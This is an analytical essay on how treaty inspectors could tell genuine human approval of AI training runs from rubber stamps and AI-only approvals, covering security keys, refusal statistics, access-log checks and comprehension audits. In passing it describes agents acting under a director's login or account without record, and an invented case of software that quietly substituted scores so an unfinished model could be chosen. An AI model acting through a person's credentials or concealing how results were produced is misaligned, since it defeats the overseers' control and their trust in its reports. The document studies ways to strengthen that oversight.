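A physical security key can help tell a person's approval from a software approval if it works only when someone touches it. The touch shows what NIST calls "authentication intent". The person has to respond deliberately to each request, which makes it harder for software to use the key without their knowledge. A laptop camera might recognise the director's face while she is reading her email, so NIST requires a further step with face recognition, such as pressing a button.

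W3C's *Web Authentication*, the main standard for these keys, defines a touch as a test of presence with a yes-or-no result, and says that it cannot verify who the user is. Under the standard, consent includes reading and understanding the request, which no key can measure. People sometimes read more into a touch than this supports. For example, CADE's *W3C proposes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard*, a summary of the standard, describes the keys as giving a website cryptographic proof that the user approved the action.

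Requiring a PIN or fingerprint narrows down who touched the key but does not identify the person by name. W3C explains that this check shows the same user returning each time, and that two people who know the same PIN count as one user. To put a name to the approval, the inspector would need the lab's record of who received the key and would have to check whether anyone else could unlock it.

The lab can also tie a signature to a particular plan. When a person uses one of these keys, the key signs a value that the website supplies. If the lab computed that value from the training plan and the code version, the signature would match only that plan and code version. Most keys have no screen to show what is being signed, so the lab should also save a copy of the page the director saw when she signed.

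This would take the director less than a minute for a successor training run, and a lab starts few of those. Requiring it on every pull request would be a nuisance and would probably encourage the workarounds that NIST describes. The lab has to set it up beforehand, because a touch can't be added to a past approval. For older approvals, the inspector needs other evidence. For example, if the director was on a flight with no internet connection when her account approved a run, somebody or something else was using the account.

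These checks can change the approved share a good deal. In the earlier example of 400 runs, 310 were approved and 50 were undetermined, so the approved share was between 77.5% and 90%. Suppose the checks show that 30 of the 310 approvals came from an AI reviewer alone, and another 60 came from accounts that agents also used, with no record of who acted. The 30 then count as unapproved and the 60 as undetermined, which puts the approved share between 55% (220/400) and 82.5% (330/400).

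### When a person accepts an AI's recommendation

Suppose an AI reviewer reads the plan and code for the flagship run, writes a half-page summary and recommends approval. The research director reads the summary, agrees, and signs with her key and PIN. She clearly gave the approval, but it is harder to say whose judgement it expresses.

Code review increasingly works this way. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, and a person decides what to do with that assessment unless the lab has turned on Copilot's own approvals. Trębacz lists developers' over-reliance on the AI reviewer among the risks OpenAI found.

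Her decision meets four of the six conditions for an approval. Whether it meets the other two, information and consideration, depends on what she was deciding. She may have used the summary to find her way around the plan and then judged the run for herself. Or she may have judged only that the AI reviewer is usually right, in which case her signature works more like a standing approval of whatever the reviewer recommends.

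A chief executive who approves a run on the chief scientist's word has surely approved it, even without opening the plan, and the chief scientist has examined the run. But if the director relies on an AI reviewer and nobody else has read the plan, no person has examined it. The Beijing rule is meant to keep people in control of AI systems that build other AI systems, so it seems reasonable to ask whether any human, either the approver or an adviser, looked at the run itself.

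In the earlier case of the AI-written memo, the AI that planned the run also argued for it. A separate AI reviewer is somewhat better, but the two could miss the same problem if they are copies of one model. This can happen at Anthropic, where Claude reviews Claude's code.

An inspector can more easily tell who made a decision when the AI does not recommend approval. During Vercel's trial, the classifier marked a change to the way the site redirects visitors as high risk, so a person had to decide. Someone reviewed, approved and merged the change, and it caused an incident, but the decision was still a human one, though a bad one. If the classifier had marked the change as low risk and the same person had also approved it, an inspector could not easily tell whether the human approval had made any difference.

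That second situation is common at Vercel, where 43% of low-risk changes still get a human review that the rules don't require. The reviewer leaves no comments in 70% of those reviews. An inspector would need to find out whether the reviewer could have blocked the change after the agent approved it. If not, the review fails the condition that an approver must be able to refuse.

AI reviewers also tend to leave fuller records than people do. Before Vercel introduced its classifier, 52% of its human approvals had no documentation. Now every pull request has a written risk assessment with quotations from the code. Copilot's reviews link to a log of the tools it used. An inspector could read careful reasoning in a file and credit it to the person who signed, when software wrote all of it.

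GitHub's usage statistics help a little in telling a person's approval from a software approval. *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (GitHub, 2026) describes separate counts for people who interact with Copilot's reviews and people whose changes Copilot only reviews automatically. But anyone who falls into both groups on the same day counts as active, so the figures can't show whether a person engaged with the review of a particular change.

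For each important approval, the lab would need to keep:

- the summary and recommendation exactly as the approver saw them, with the time and the AI model's version
- the instructions the AI reviewer followed, which can vary between changes because Copilot reads them from the branch under review
- which original documents the approver opened, and when
- the names of any people whose advice the approver relied on, and what they had examined
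- who asked for the change, as well as who or what wrote it, since GitHub does not count an approval from the person who told Copilot to create the pull request
- the approver's own reasons, in a separate field from the AI's

The last item is the most informative if the approver writes it before seeing the recommendation. The director would read the plan, enter a provisional decision with two or three sentences of explanation, and only then open the AI's assessment. If she changed her mind, the record would show what she thought before and after. This takes longer, so a lab might reserve it for successor runs and changes to agents' permissions. The explanation is not conclusive either, because she could have asked another AI to write it.

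If a lab has kept only the AI's summary and the director's signature, the inspector can show that the director agreed to the run but not that any person examined it. The inspector should report such runs separately, as approved on AI advice alone, so that the governments can decide whether to accept them under their agreement.

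## Signs that an approval was a rubber stamp

The research director can sign with her own key and PIN without having looked at the plan. No system logs whether she read it, so an inspector has to infer that from what the systems do log, such as how quickly she answered, how many other requests she handled that day, and whether she ever sent anything back.

### How long the approver had

A very short interval between request and approval can prove that the approver didn't have time to read the whole document. Suppose the plan for the flagship run is 9,000 words long and the director approved it four minutes after the request arrived. Even at 600 words a minute, faster than most people read technical prose, the plan takes 15 minutes to read, so she can't have read all of it in that time. The inspector would learn almost nothing from an interval of 64 hours, because the director might have studied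 the plan all weekend or opened it for the first time on Monday morning and approved it four seconds later.

The proof fails if the director saw the plan before the formal request. She may have read a draft on Thursday and needed only four minutes to check what had changed. The inspector should measure the time from when she could first open the text, and compare the draft with the final version. If an agent wrote the plan, the file's history may show that time to the second. An approval at 16:30 is a much worse sign if an agent finished the plan at 16:26 than if the plan had been in a shared folder all week.

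The calculation also needs the time of the approval, since a change can wait for hours between approval and merging. Gerrit and Phabricator, two code-review tools, make that time available, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022).

The size of an approved change can mislead in both directions. Approving 20,000 changed lines in two minutes is weaker evidence of a rubber stamp if a program generated all but 100 of them. Approval time is least useful as a test for small changes. Anyone can read a one-line change to a token budget in ten seconds, so a ten-second approval is consistent with either reading it or ignoring it.

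### How many approvals one person gave

An inspector can avoid most disputes about when someone began reviewing a request by adding up that person's approvals over a longer period. If someone gave *n* approvals in *W* hours of work, they spent an average of at most *W*/*n* hours on each, whatever order they read things in. A director who approved 60 requests in a four-hour afternoon had an average of at most four minutes for each, and less if she also answered email. She might have read them all the day before, but that possibility matters little when the count covers a month.

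An approver's average time per request is weak evidence of how long she spent on any one of them. If she approved 60 requests in an afternoon, she could have spent two hours on the flagship run and two minutes on each of the others, which might even be a sensible way to divide the time. The count also has to cover every system she uses, because she may be approving tickets, pull requests and agents' permission prompts at once, and each log on its own could look reasonable.

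If the log shows 50 approvals within ten seconds, the person did not consider them one at a time during those ten seconds. But they may have already read a single document describing 50 nearly identical runs and then approved the whole list, which can be a real decision about all of them. Or the software may have stored the approvals while the person was offline and sent them together. The inspector should check whether the items belonged together and whether a description of all of them existed before the first approval. Fifty unrelated requests with no common description strongly suggest a rubber stamp.

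### What a refusal rate can show

A director who has never refused anything looks like a rubber stamp. Whether she is one depends on how many weak proposals reach her.

Suppose an inspector initially thinks the director is equally likely to be careful or to approve everything unread. Suppose also that a careful director refuses 90% of weak proposals and never refuses a sound one. The records show 50 requests and no refusals.

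If one proposal in five is weak and a careful director refuses 90% of the weak ones, she refuses any given proposal with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The chance that she approves 50 in a row is 0.82⁵⁰, or about 0.00005, so an inspector who finds 50 approvals and no refusals can be nearly certain that the director was a rubber stamp.

Now suppose that team leaders drop most weak proposals before they reach her, so that only one in a hundred is weak. The probability of refusing a given request falls to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the chance of 50 approvals in a row rises to 0.991⁵⁰, or about 0.64. A rubber stamp would approve all 50 with probability 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a rubber stamp is now:

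(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 0.61

After fifty approvals out of fifty, the inspector's estimate of the probability that the director is rubber-stamping has risen only from 50% to 61%. With proposals this good, a careful director would have to review 332 requests to have a 95% chance of refusing at least one. At 50 large runs a year, that would take more than six years.

The inspector should look at what happened before requests reached the director. Withdrawn tickets, and plans that the team rewrote after an informal conversation, would support the lab's claim that it filters proposals early. Approved runs that failed because of an obvious flaw in the plan would suggest that neither the early filtering nor the director was catching weak proposals. A few refusals on file are not much reassurance, because a lab that knows the inspector will count them can send the director some hopeless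 proposals to turn down.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that people approve 97% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier company figure of 93%. These high rates alone don't show approval fatigue, because if 97% of the prompts are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Anthropic thinks most of them are probably for safe, routine commands.

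A test with known dangerous commands avoids this problem. According to the software company Hyrax, which summarised Anthropic's results, testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic published these numbers to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Still, the low catch rate is far stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97%, because the commands were already known to be dangerous.

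Given the fall from 17% to 5%, an inspector has more reason to suspect approvals from the end of a long queue than those from the start, even when the same person gave both.

Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual prompts by reflex. That may be right, though users also reject plans to ask for different ones. The finding is mildly encouraging for approvals of training runs, which are more like plans than single commands. Volume may matter too, since a lab director who considers each of five decisions a month might approve five hundred without thinking.

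### Comments and requests for changes

Code reviewers often leave no comments, and this was true before AI agents became common. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests in five large software projects and found that reviewers left no comments on 64.7% of the pull requests. (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", which reviewers often write when they have nothing else to add.) The researchers read a selection by hand and judged that superficial review was 3.5 times as frequent when there were no comments as when there were some.

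Given that ratio, an approval without comments is a useful warning sign but doesn't prove that the reviewer skimmed the change. If reviewers had skimmed 8% of the changes they commented on, they would have skimmed 28% of those they didn't, and most approvals without comments would still have been genuine. The study also found no significant difference in how often teams had to reopen the related issues, but developers added more commits after approval when the review had no comments. An inspector tracing a training run should therefore be especially careful to compare the approved code with the merged code when the reviewer left no comments.

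Agents' own pull requests draw discussion even less often. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) studied 7,191 that agents had submitted to popular Python projects and found that 69.8% had no comments or discussion. This percentage and the earlier one measure slightly different things in different projects, so the gap between them isn't evidence of a decline. Nearly all the pull requests without discussion came from OpenAI's Codex, and the projects merged 95.7% of those they had decided on.

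Hasan and colleagues then tried to explain why people had accepted some silent changes and rejected others. They measured the code's complexity, quality warnings and security flaws before and after each change. Accepted and rejected changes were similar on these measures, and 37% of all the silent changes made the code more complex while only 3% made it simpler. An inspector in the same position would find no stated reason for the decision and could not reconstruct one from the code. The person may still have had a good reason without recording it, since someone who spends an hour directing an agent and reading its output has no need to leave comments for themselves.

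Approvals from several people don't necessarily show that anyone checked the work. In data from 2023, Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, found that 8.4% of merged pull requests had approvals from several reviewers but no comments from any of them. Each reviewer may have assumed that another had read the code.

A specific request for changes is better evidence of review than a comment. If the director asks why the plan uses 2 trillion tokens, and the next version has a different number and an explanation, she must have seen at least that part of the plan or taken advice from someone who had. The inspector should check that someone acted on the request. "Please add more detail" is weak evidence because it fits any document, and an approver can ask an AI to write a convincing technical question. A lack of requests is only weak evidence of a rubber stamp, because a good plan may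 not need changes.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

Nobody has published figures of this kind for approvals inside a leading AI lab. The nearest evidence is a study by Bodkin and colleagues of open-source AI projects, whose reviews are public. It covers 224 organisations on GitHub and 2,135 codebases, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. Bodkin and colleagues compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, when none of their methods for detecting AI-written code found any.

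The study counted a pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks of its creation. The comment rate was the number of line-specific comments from humans per thousand lines changed, and included only pull requests that a human reviewed. The study separated out 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, usually with automation. It divided everyone else's changes by whether an AI tool had left a trace in them.

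The table uses the study's monthly figures. The last column, and the averages for early 2024, are calculated from them.

| Period and group | Reviewed by a human, all changes counted equally | Reviewed by a human, codebases weighted by contributors | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, no AI detected | 77% | 72% | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| Early 2024, high-volume accounts | 49% | 42% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
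| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 78% | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 78% | 1.44 | 1.11 |
| June 2026, high-volume accounts | 20% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.6 |

Humans reviewed around 80% of changes without detected AI use throughout. For the high-volume accounts, the reviewed share fell from about half to below 30% in 2026, and these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the others.

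Changes with detected AI use were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when codebases are weighted by their number of active contributors. A few very busy codebases with light review seem to account for the gap, so using AI may not lead the same people to review less.

The figure for high-volume accounts is not robust either. Among codebases that were active throughout the study, these accounts had a quarterly median review rate of 40%, so part of the fall below 30% came from projects that entered the data later. When weighted by contributors, the rate barely changed from early 2024, although the margins of error are wide. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and did not examine whether its members used AI. Their detection methods also miss a lot of AI use, so the 17% of pull requests with traces of AI by the end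 of the study is a minimum, and some changes in the "no AI detected" rows are surely AI-written.

Comments per line fell partly because the changes got larger. The average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to about 600, and AI-assisted changes averaged about 770. Comments per reviewed change fell by only about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.1. Reviewers may still have read less carefully, since they had more to read, but the line counts include generated files that nobody would read closely.

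Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as reasons to investigate. They warn that a stable figure does not show that people understand the code, so they would question the people directly. The results also come only from open-source projects, where the pressures differ from those inside a lab. Comparing the two kinds of measure may be most useful to an inspector, because the share of changes with a human review hardly moved for most developers while the number of comments per line halved. A lab could therefore truthfully report a steady review rate without revealing that reviewers were commenting less.

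### Claim denials at Cigna

Rubber-stamping has a longer history in other industries. Many American states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, used an algorithm called PXDX to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. The algorithm sent mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

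Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in January and February. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. This calculation relies on the number of denials, not the 1.2-second average, so it would hold even if Cigna disputed that average.

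Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care because of them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna members later sued in a federal court in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

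The doctors in this case refused nearly everything put in front of them, so an inspector who treated refusals as a sign of care would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The inspector should look instead at how often the person departs from the software's recommendations. When an AI reviewer advises a research director, the inspector should count both her approvals and her refusals that went against its advice.

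A denial letter alone did not show that the review was a rubber stamp. The letter that prompted the story had a doctor's signature and a medical reason, that a $350 blood test was not "medically necessary". The reporters also had a spreadsheet that Cigna used as a monthly scorecard, with the number of cases each doctor had handled, and former Cigna doctors who could explain that the numbers in the PXDX column were denials. Appeals would have exposed few wrong denials, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. The patient with the blood test did appeal, and won after seven months, when an outside doctor read his file.

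A lab may well keep something like the scorecard, because managers who worry about slow approvals will want to know how many each person handles and how fast. An inspector should ask for those reports along with the approvals.

### Mortgage affidavits

In the "robo-signing" that came to light in the United States in 2010, a small number of people signed huge numbers of sworn statements for mortgage companies. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* explains that lawyers uncovered the practice by questioning employees under oath in contested foreclosures.

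The best-known transcript is the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). Stephan led a team at GMAC Mortgage that prepared documents for foreclosures across the country. He testified that he signed between 6,000 and 8,000 documents a month, and that about 400 requests came in each day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each. He also said he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit supporting a request for judgment without a trial. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours. The 400 included other kinds of document, so both statements could be true, but he must have gone through most of the others very quickly.

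The affidavits looked in order because each had his signature, his title and a notary's certification. Although he swore to everything in each affidavit, Stephan said under questioning that he did not read every paragraph. He said he checked the borrower's name and compared the amounts owed with the company's computer system. One paragraph in the affidavit before him stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but he did not check for attachments. He also did not sign in front of the notary. ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that he admitted he never read the paperwork, which is harsher than his own account of reading part of each affidavit.

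Nobody else in his department checked the rest of the contents, and he relied on outside lawyers to get them right. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed similar documents at Chase Bank, testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica. The same thing could happen at a lab if the director relied on a team leader who had relied on an agent's summary.

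Stephan said that his method followed GMAC's procedures. The company, by then part of Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states. *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (National Mortgage Professional, 2010) includes the company's statement, which stressed that foreclosure began only after many months of missed payments and after every effort to avoid it had failed. That may well have been true of most borrowers, but it does not show that Stephan reviewed the documents he signed. Similarly, a lab's assurance that a training run was safe would not show that anyone had examined it beforehand.

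No one could have learned any of this from the signed documents, and Stephan kept no log of what he signed. It came out only when a lawyer for one homeowner took sworn testimony about what happened between the document's arrival and the signature. The lawyer asked simple questions, such as whether Stephan read every paragraph and who was in the room. An inspector could ask a research director much the same questions.

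### Inspection rounds at nuclear plants

Operators at nuclear power plants walk set routes during each shift, checking equipment and logging what they find. On 1 March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire compared one operator's log with the security department's records of which doors his key card had opened. The operator had logged "SAT", for satisfactory, in areas he had not entered, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-30* (1992). (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

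Random checks found similar entries by several operators at the Millstone plant but none at Haddam Neck. Oyster Creek discovered its own cases by comparing door records with rounds. At least one person lost his job, and several others resigned or were suspended. The NRC then had its inspectors look into record-keeping at plants nationwide. It reported in *Verification of Plant Records (Generic Letter 93-03)* (1993) that about 30 sites had at least one mismatch between door records and logs.

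Some operators said they had understood their signature to mean that somebody had done the round, not that they had done it themselves. At one plant, managers found that operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because they had to keep putting on and taking off protective clothing. When a shift required several rounds, operators at some plants did the first thoroughly and the second much less so, much as the testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The NRC issued violation notices to the companies whose logs contained false entries but did not fine them, because the companies had found the problems themselves or in the audits that followed, and had taken action.

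A lab should expect the same excuses, and some will be fair. Before accusing an approver, an inspector should find out what the lab told people an approval meant and whether anyone could have done the reading in the time available. If nobody could have, the fault lies mainly with whoever set the workload.

The operators were caught because a different department kept a second record for a different purpose. At a lab, the closest equivalent is probably the document system's log of who opened which file. If the director approved the flagship plan at 16:30 on Monday but her account never opened it, the inspector has the same kind of mismatch as in the Seabrook case. Records of meetings, video calls and searches through test results could be used in the same way. Such records are most convincing when the research team can't edit them.

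A mismatch isn't conclusive, since the director could have read the plan on paper or on a colleague's screen. The nuclear plants had a similar problem, because some had far fewer computerised doors than others. A match isn't conclusive either, since an opened file does not show that anyone read it, just as an open door did not show that the operator had looked at the gauges. An agent working under the director's login may also have opened the file.

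Comparisons of this kind work best on people who don't expect them. Once approvers know that an inspector will check whether they opened the plan, they will open it, and some will leave it on the screen while they do something else. Even after publicity about the 1992 cases, some operators still logged rounds they had not completed. Paradies (2018) quotes a 2017 NRC investigation in which at least 13 had done so. But a lab under a treaty would have lawyers thinking about what the inspector might compare. An agreement should therefore require labs to preserve a wide range of access logs from the start, and let the inspector choose later, without notice, which ones to compare with the approvals.

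## Testing whether approvers understood what they approved

Records can show that approvers looked at a plan, but somebody has to question or test them to find out whether they understood it. Suppose the research director kept the flagship plan open for 50 minutes, asked two questions about it and then signed. An inspector would find none of the usual signs of a rubber stamp, but the director may still think the run will last eight days when it is planned for 24, or not have realised that the finished model will take over the lab's research agents.

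### The argument for requiring comprehension

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless, for reasons that come down to four claims:

1. The Beijing rule requires human approval so that people stay in control of AI systems that build other AI systems.
2. An approval gives people control only if the approver would notice a bad proposal and refuse it.
3. People can't reliably notice what is wrong with work they don't understand.
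4. AI systems now produce work faster than the people responsible for it can understand it.

If all four are true, a growing share of approvals no longer gives anyone control, however carefully the lab records them. Calling them "meaningless" would still be a little strong, because an approval also settles who is responsible and slows the lab down, though neither effect would stop a dangerous run.

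Bodkin and colleagues base their claim about speed partly on researchers' accounts of their own work. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These remarks and the fall in review comments per line in open-source projects suggest a problem, but they don't show how much understanding people have lost. Several experiments have tried to measure that.

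### What people understand when AI does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without an assistant averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). If the assistant made no difference, a gap that large would occur in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill an approver most needs. The group without an assistant probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them.

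Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, told the participants in advance that they would be quizzed, so they had some reason to learn. The company describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

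Learning a library in half an hour is very different from approving a training run. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, since people using agents don't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested coding agents and found that users did better on their first task but understood their own code less well. They were no better at extending it once they no longer had the agent.

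Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured understanding by planting errors in code. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short program themselves and produced another with a chatbot. The experimenter then added errors to both programs, and the participants looked for them. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and worked 20% faster on it.

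By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later test scores, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

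The questions a director asked an AI about a plan seem to matter more than whether she used one to read it. If the lab keeps her conversations with the assistant, an inspector can check what she asked. Asking why the last test run became unstable is a better sign that she understood the plan than asking for five bullet points.

The experiments lasted hours, far less time than the years approvers spend on the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing AI erodes the skills needed to do it well. Someone who only approves work gets little practice doing it, so they are least prepared for the rare case in which they need to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same point about industrial automation in 1983. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users who approve smooth, easily skimmed plans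 with little scrutiny will teach the agents to write more of them.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas with an agent the user has to authorise actions while following a long plan. The difference is real, but the feedback loop is still a hypothesis, and none of the experiments above followed approvers for months.

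Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect oversight to fail suddenly. While the AI performs well, nobody notices that the person overseeing it understands less and less. When something goes wrong, that person has to find errors in the output, rebuild the reasoning behind it, and recognise when the work should stop. Lin and colleagues think strength in one of these abilities can't make up for weakness in another. They call the minimum understanding needed for all three the Cognitive Integrity Threshold.

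They put no number on the threshold and leave each field to define its own. They also have no data of their own showing that oversight collapses at some point rather than getting steadily worse. In either case, they recommend that institutions regularly test overseers without AI help, for instance by asking them to diagnose a bug planted in the code.

### Relying on tests, colleagues and automated review

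Someone working alone can't notice faults in work they don't understand, but a research director can rely on tests, colleagues and AI reviewers to find them. Even before AI agents, no director understood every part of a large training run.

Tests are a good reason for confidence in whatever they check. If the new optimiser gives the same results on 512 chips as on eight, the director doesn't need to read its code, but she does need to know what the test covered. A run that trains three times as long as planned would pass a test for software faults, because the extra length isn't a software fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research that found experienced developers often assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

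An approver can also reasonably rely on a colleague, as a chief executive relies on the chief scientist, provided the chain of trust ends with someone who has examined the work.

In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, an automated classifier caught far more of them than people did. Bodkin and colleagues accept that AI review is useful, but not as a replacement for human understanding until someone proves it adequate. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents, too, can struggle to understand code, but neither this finding nor Bodkin and colleagues' objection shows that people would do better.

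The purpose of the Beijing rule gives a stronger reason not to rely on automated review alone. If AI systems both designed the run and found it safe, a director who understands neither step isn't controlling them, even though she may well be right to trust them.

The comprehension requirement therefore seems sound in a weaker form, where the approver doesn't have to understand everything. Each important part of the run should have a responsible person who understands it. The approver should understand the decision: what the run is for, how it differs from the last one, what could go wrong, and who has checked the parts she can't judge.

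### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in the form of regular oral examinations. Outside auditors who match the technical knowledge of the lab's own experts would work inside the lab for months. A lab could also use internal auditors held to the same standard.

The auditors first choose a contribution, such as the switch to the new optimiser. They may pick it at random, for its importance, or because of a warning sign. Then they study the design documents, code, run logs and decision records without telling the team. If these already show that people were closely involved, the auditors can drop the case with a written explanation, unless they picked it at random.

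The team finds out when the auditors ask for a meeting. The meeting has to take place before the team has time to learn anything it didn't know, though Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days that allows. If the lab misses the deadline, the contribution is on hold until the meeting happens.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the defence of a doctoral thesis. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or answer questions. They also have to say when an answer depends on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors would probably have to watch for AI use. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

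How much the contributors have to know depends on the topic.

| Tier | Topics | What the contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team did the work | They can explain and justify it in detail, including how it fails |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | They know what the results were, how the team got them and what looked odd |
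| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

The lowest tier exists because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model behaves as it does. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important point, but no single contributor has to know everything.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In the first, a team has built software that runs many small experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, the leader says the software leaves it out. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments. The software could therefore have selected a half-finished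 model as the best, and nobody in the room knows whether it has. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every pull request and all the automated checks had passed.

In the second case, an engineer got a strange result from an evaluation, reran the evaluation and reported only the second result. When questioned, the engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, because the engineer understands what happened and can reason about the mistake. So a pass shows that people understood their work, but they may still have done it badly.

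The three grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps left by someone who recently quit, and comes with a deadline for closing them. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The contributors must then stop developing the contribution, and the lab must hold back every system that depends on it, even from internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. An appeal doesn't lift the restrictions. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its right to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases.

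If the optimiser team failed after the flagship run, the lab could not use the finished model to power its research agents. This heavy penalty gives a lab good reason to make sure somebody understands the optimiser before the run starts.

The audit examines the people who directed the work, and the research director who approved the run may not attend. A pass would therefore show that somebody at the lab understood the run, but not necessarily that she did. To test her understanding, an agreement would have to require her to attend and answer for her decision. The inspector could then ask her what the run was meant to produce and what test result would have made her refuse it.

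No frontier lab has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two auditors would work full time for three months, about 1,000 hours in total or roughly 45 hours per audit. Lab staff would spend about 150 hours, nearly all in the meetings. Neither figure includes the time needed to train the auditors or give them access to the lab's systems.

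Failures in the pilot would not stop any work. The pilot would mainly test whether the method is practical and whether two auditors grading separately reach the same result at least 90% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

### Cramming, blame and independence

Contributors could study the work just before the meeting. To counter this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, questions that the team hasn't seen, and follow-up questions that go beyond a rehearsed answer. These should catch people who have memorised a summary, but they are less likely to catch an engineer who spends two evenings asking an AI system to explain the code until she understands it. Her understanding at the meeting doesn't show that she understood the work when she approved it. The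 auditors would have to look for evidence from the time of the approval, such as questions she asked or changes she requested.

The audits could also turn staff into scapegoats. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Bodkin and colleagues would hold the team responsible as a group, forbid the lab to punish anyone for a poor result, and not ask anyone to explain what nobody in the field can explain. These rules would help, but people will still remember who couldn't answer when a failure halts their team's work.

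Lin and colleagues would place more of the responsibility on the institution. If a job gives someone no realistic chance to understand what they sign, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the person's role, add a second reviewer, or make somebody else responsible. A lab that sends its director 60 requests in an afternoon has caused her failure to understand them.

Internal auditors may be pressured to pass a contribution before a release date, and outside firms may depend on the lab for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer compulsory audits in which the lab can't choose its auditor and a separate board oversees the auditors' work. In a treaty, the verification body could employ the auditors itself, so they wouldn't depend on the lab for income. But an inspector from a rival country would learn a great deal about how to build the model from 90 minutes of questions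 about architecture and design decisions. Limiting the questions to the approval would reveal less about the model, but it would also test less of what the approver understood.

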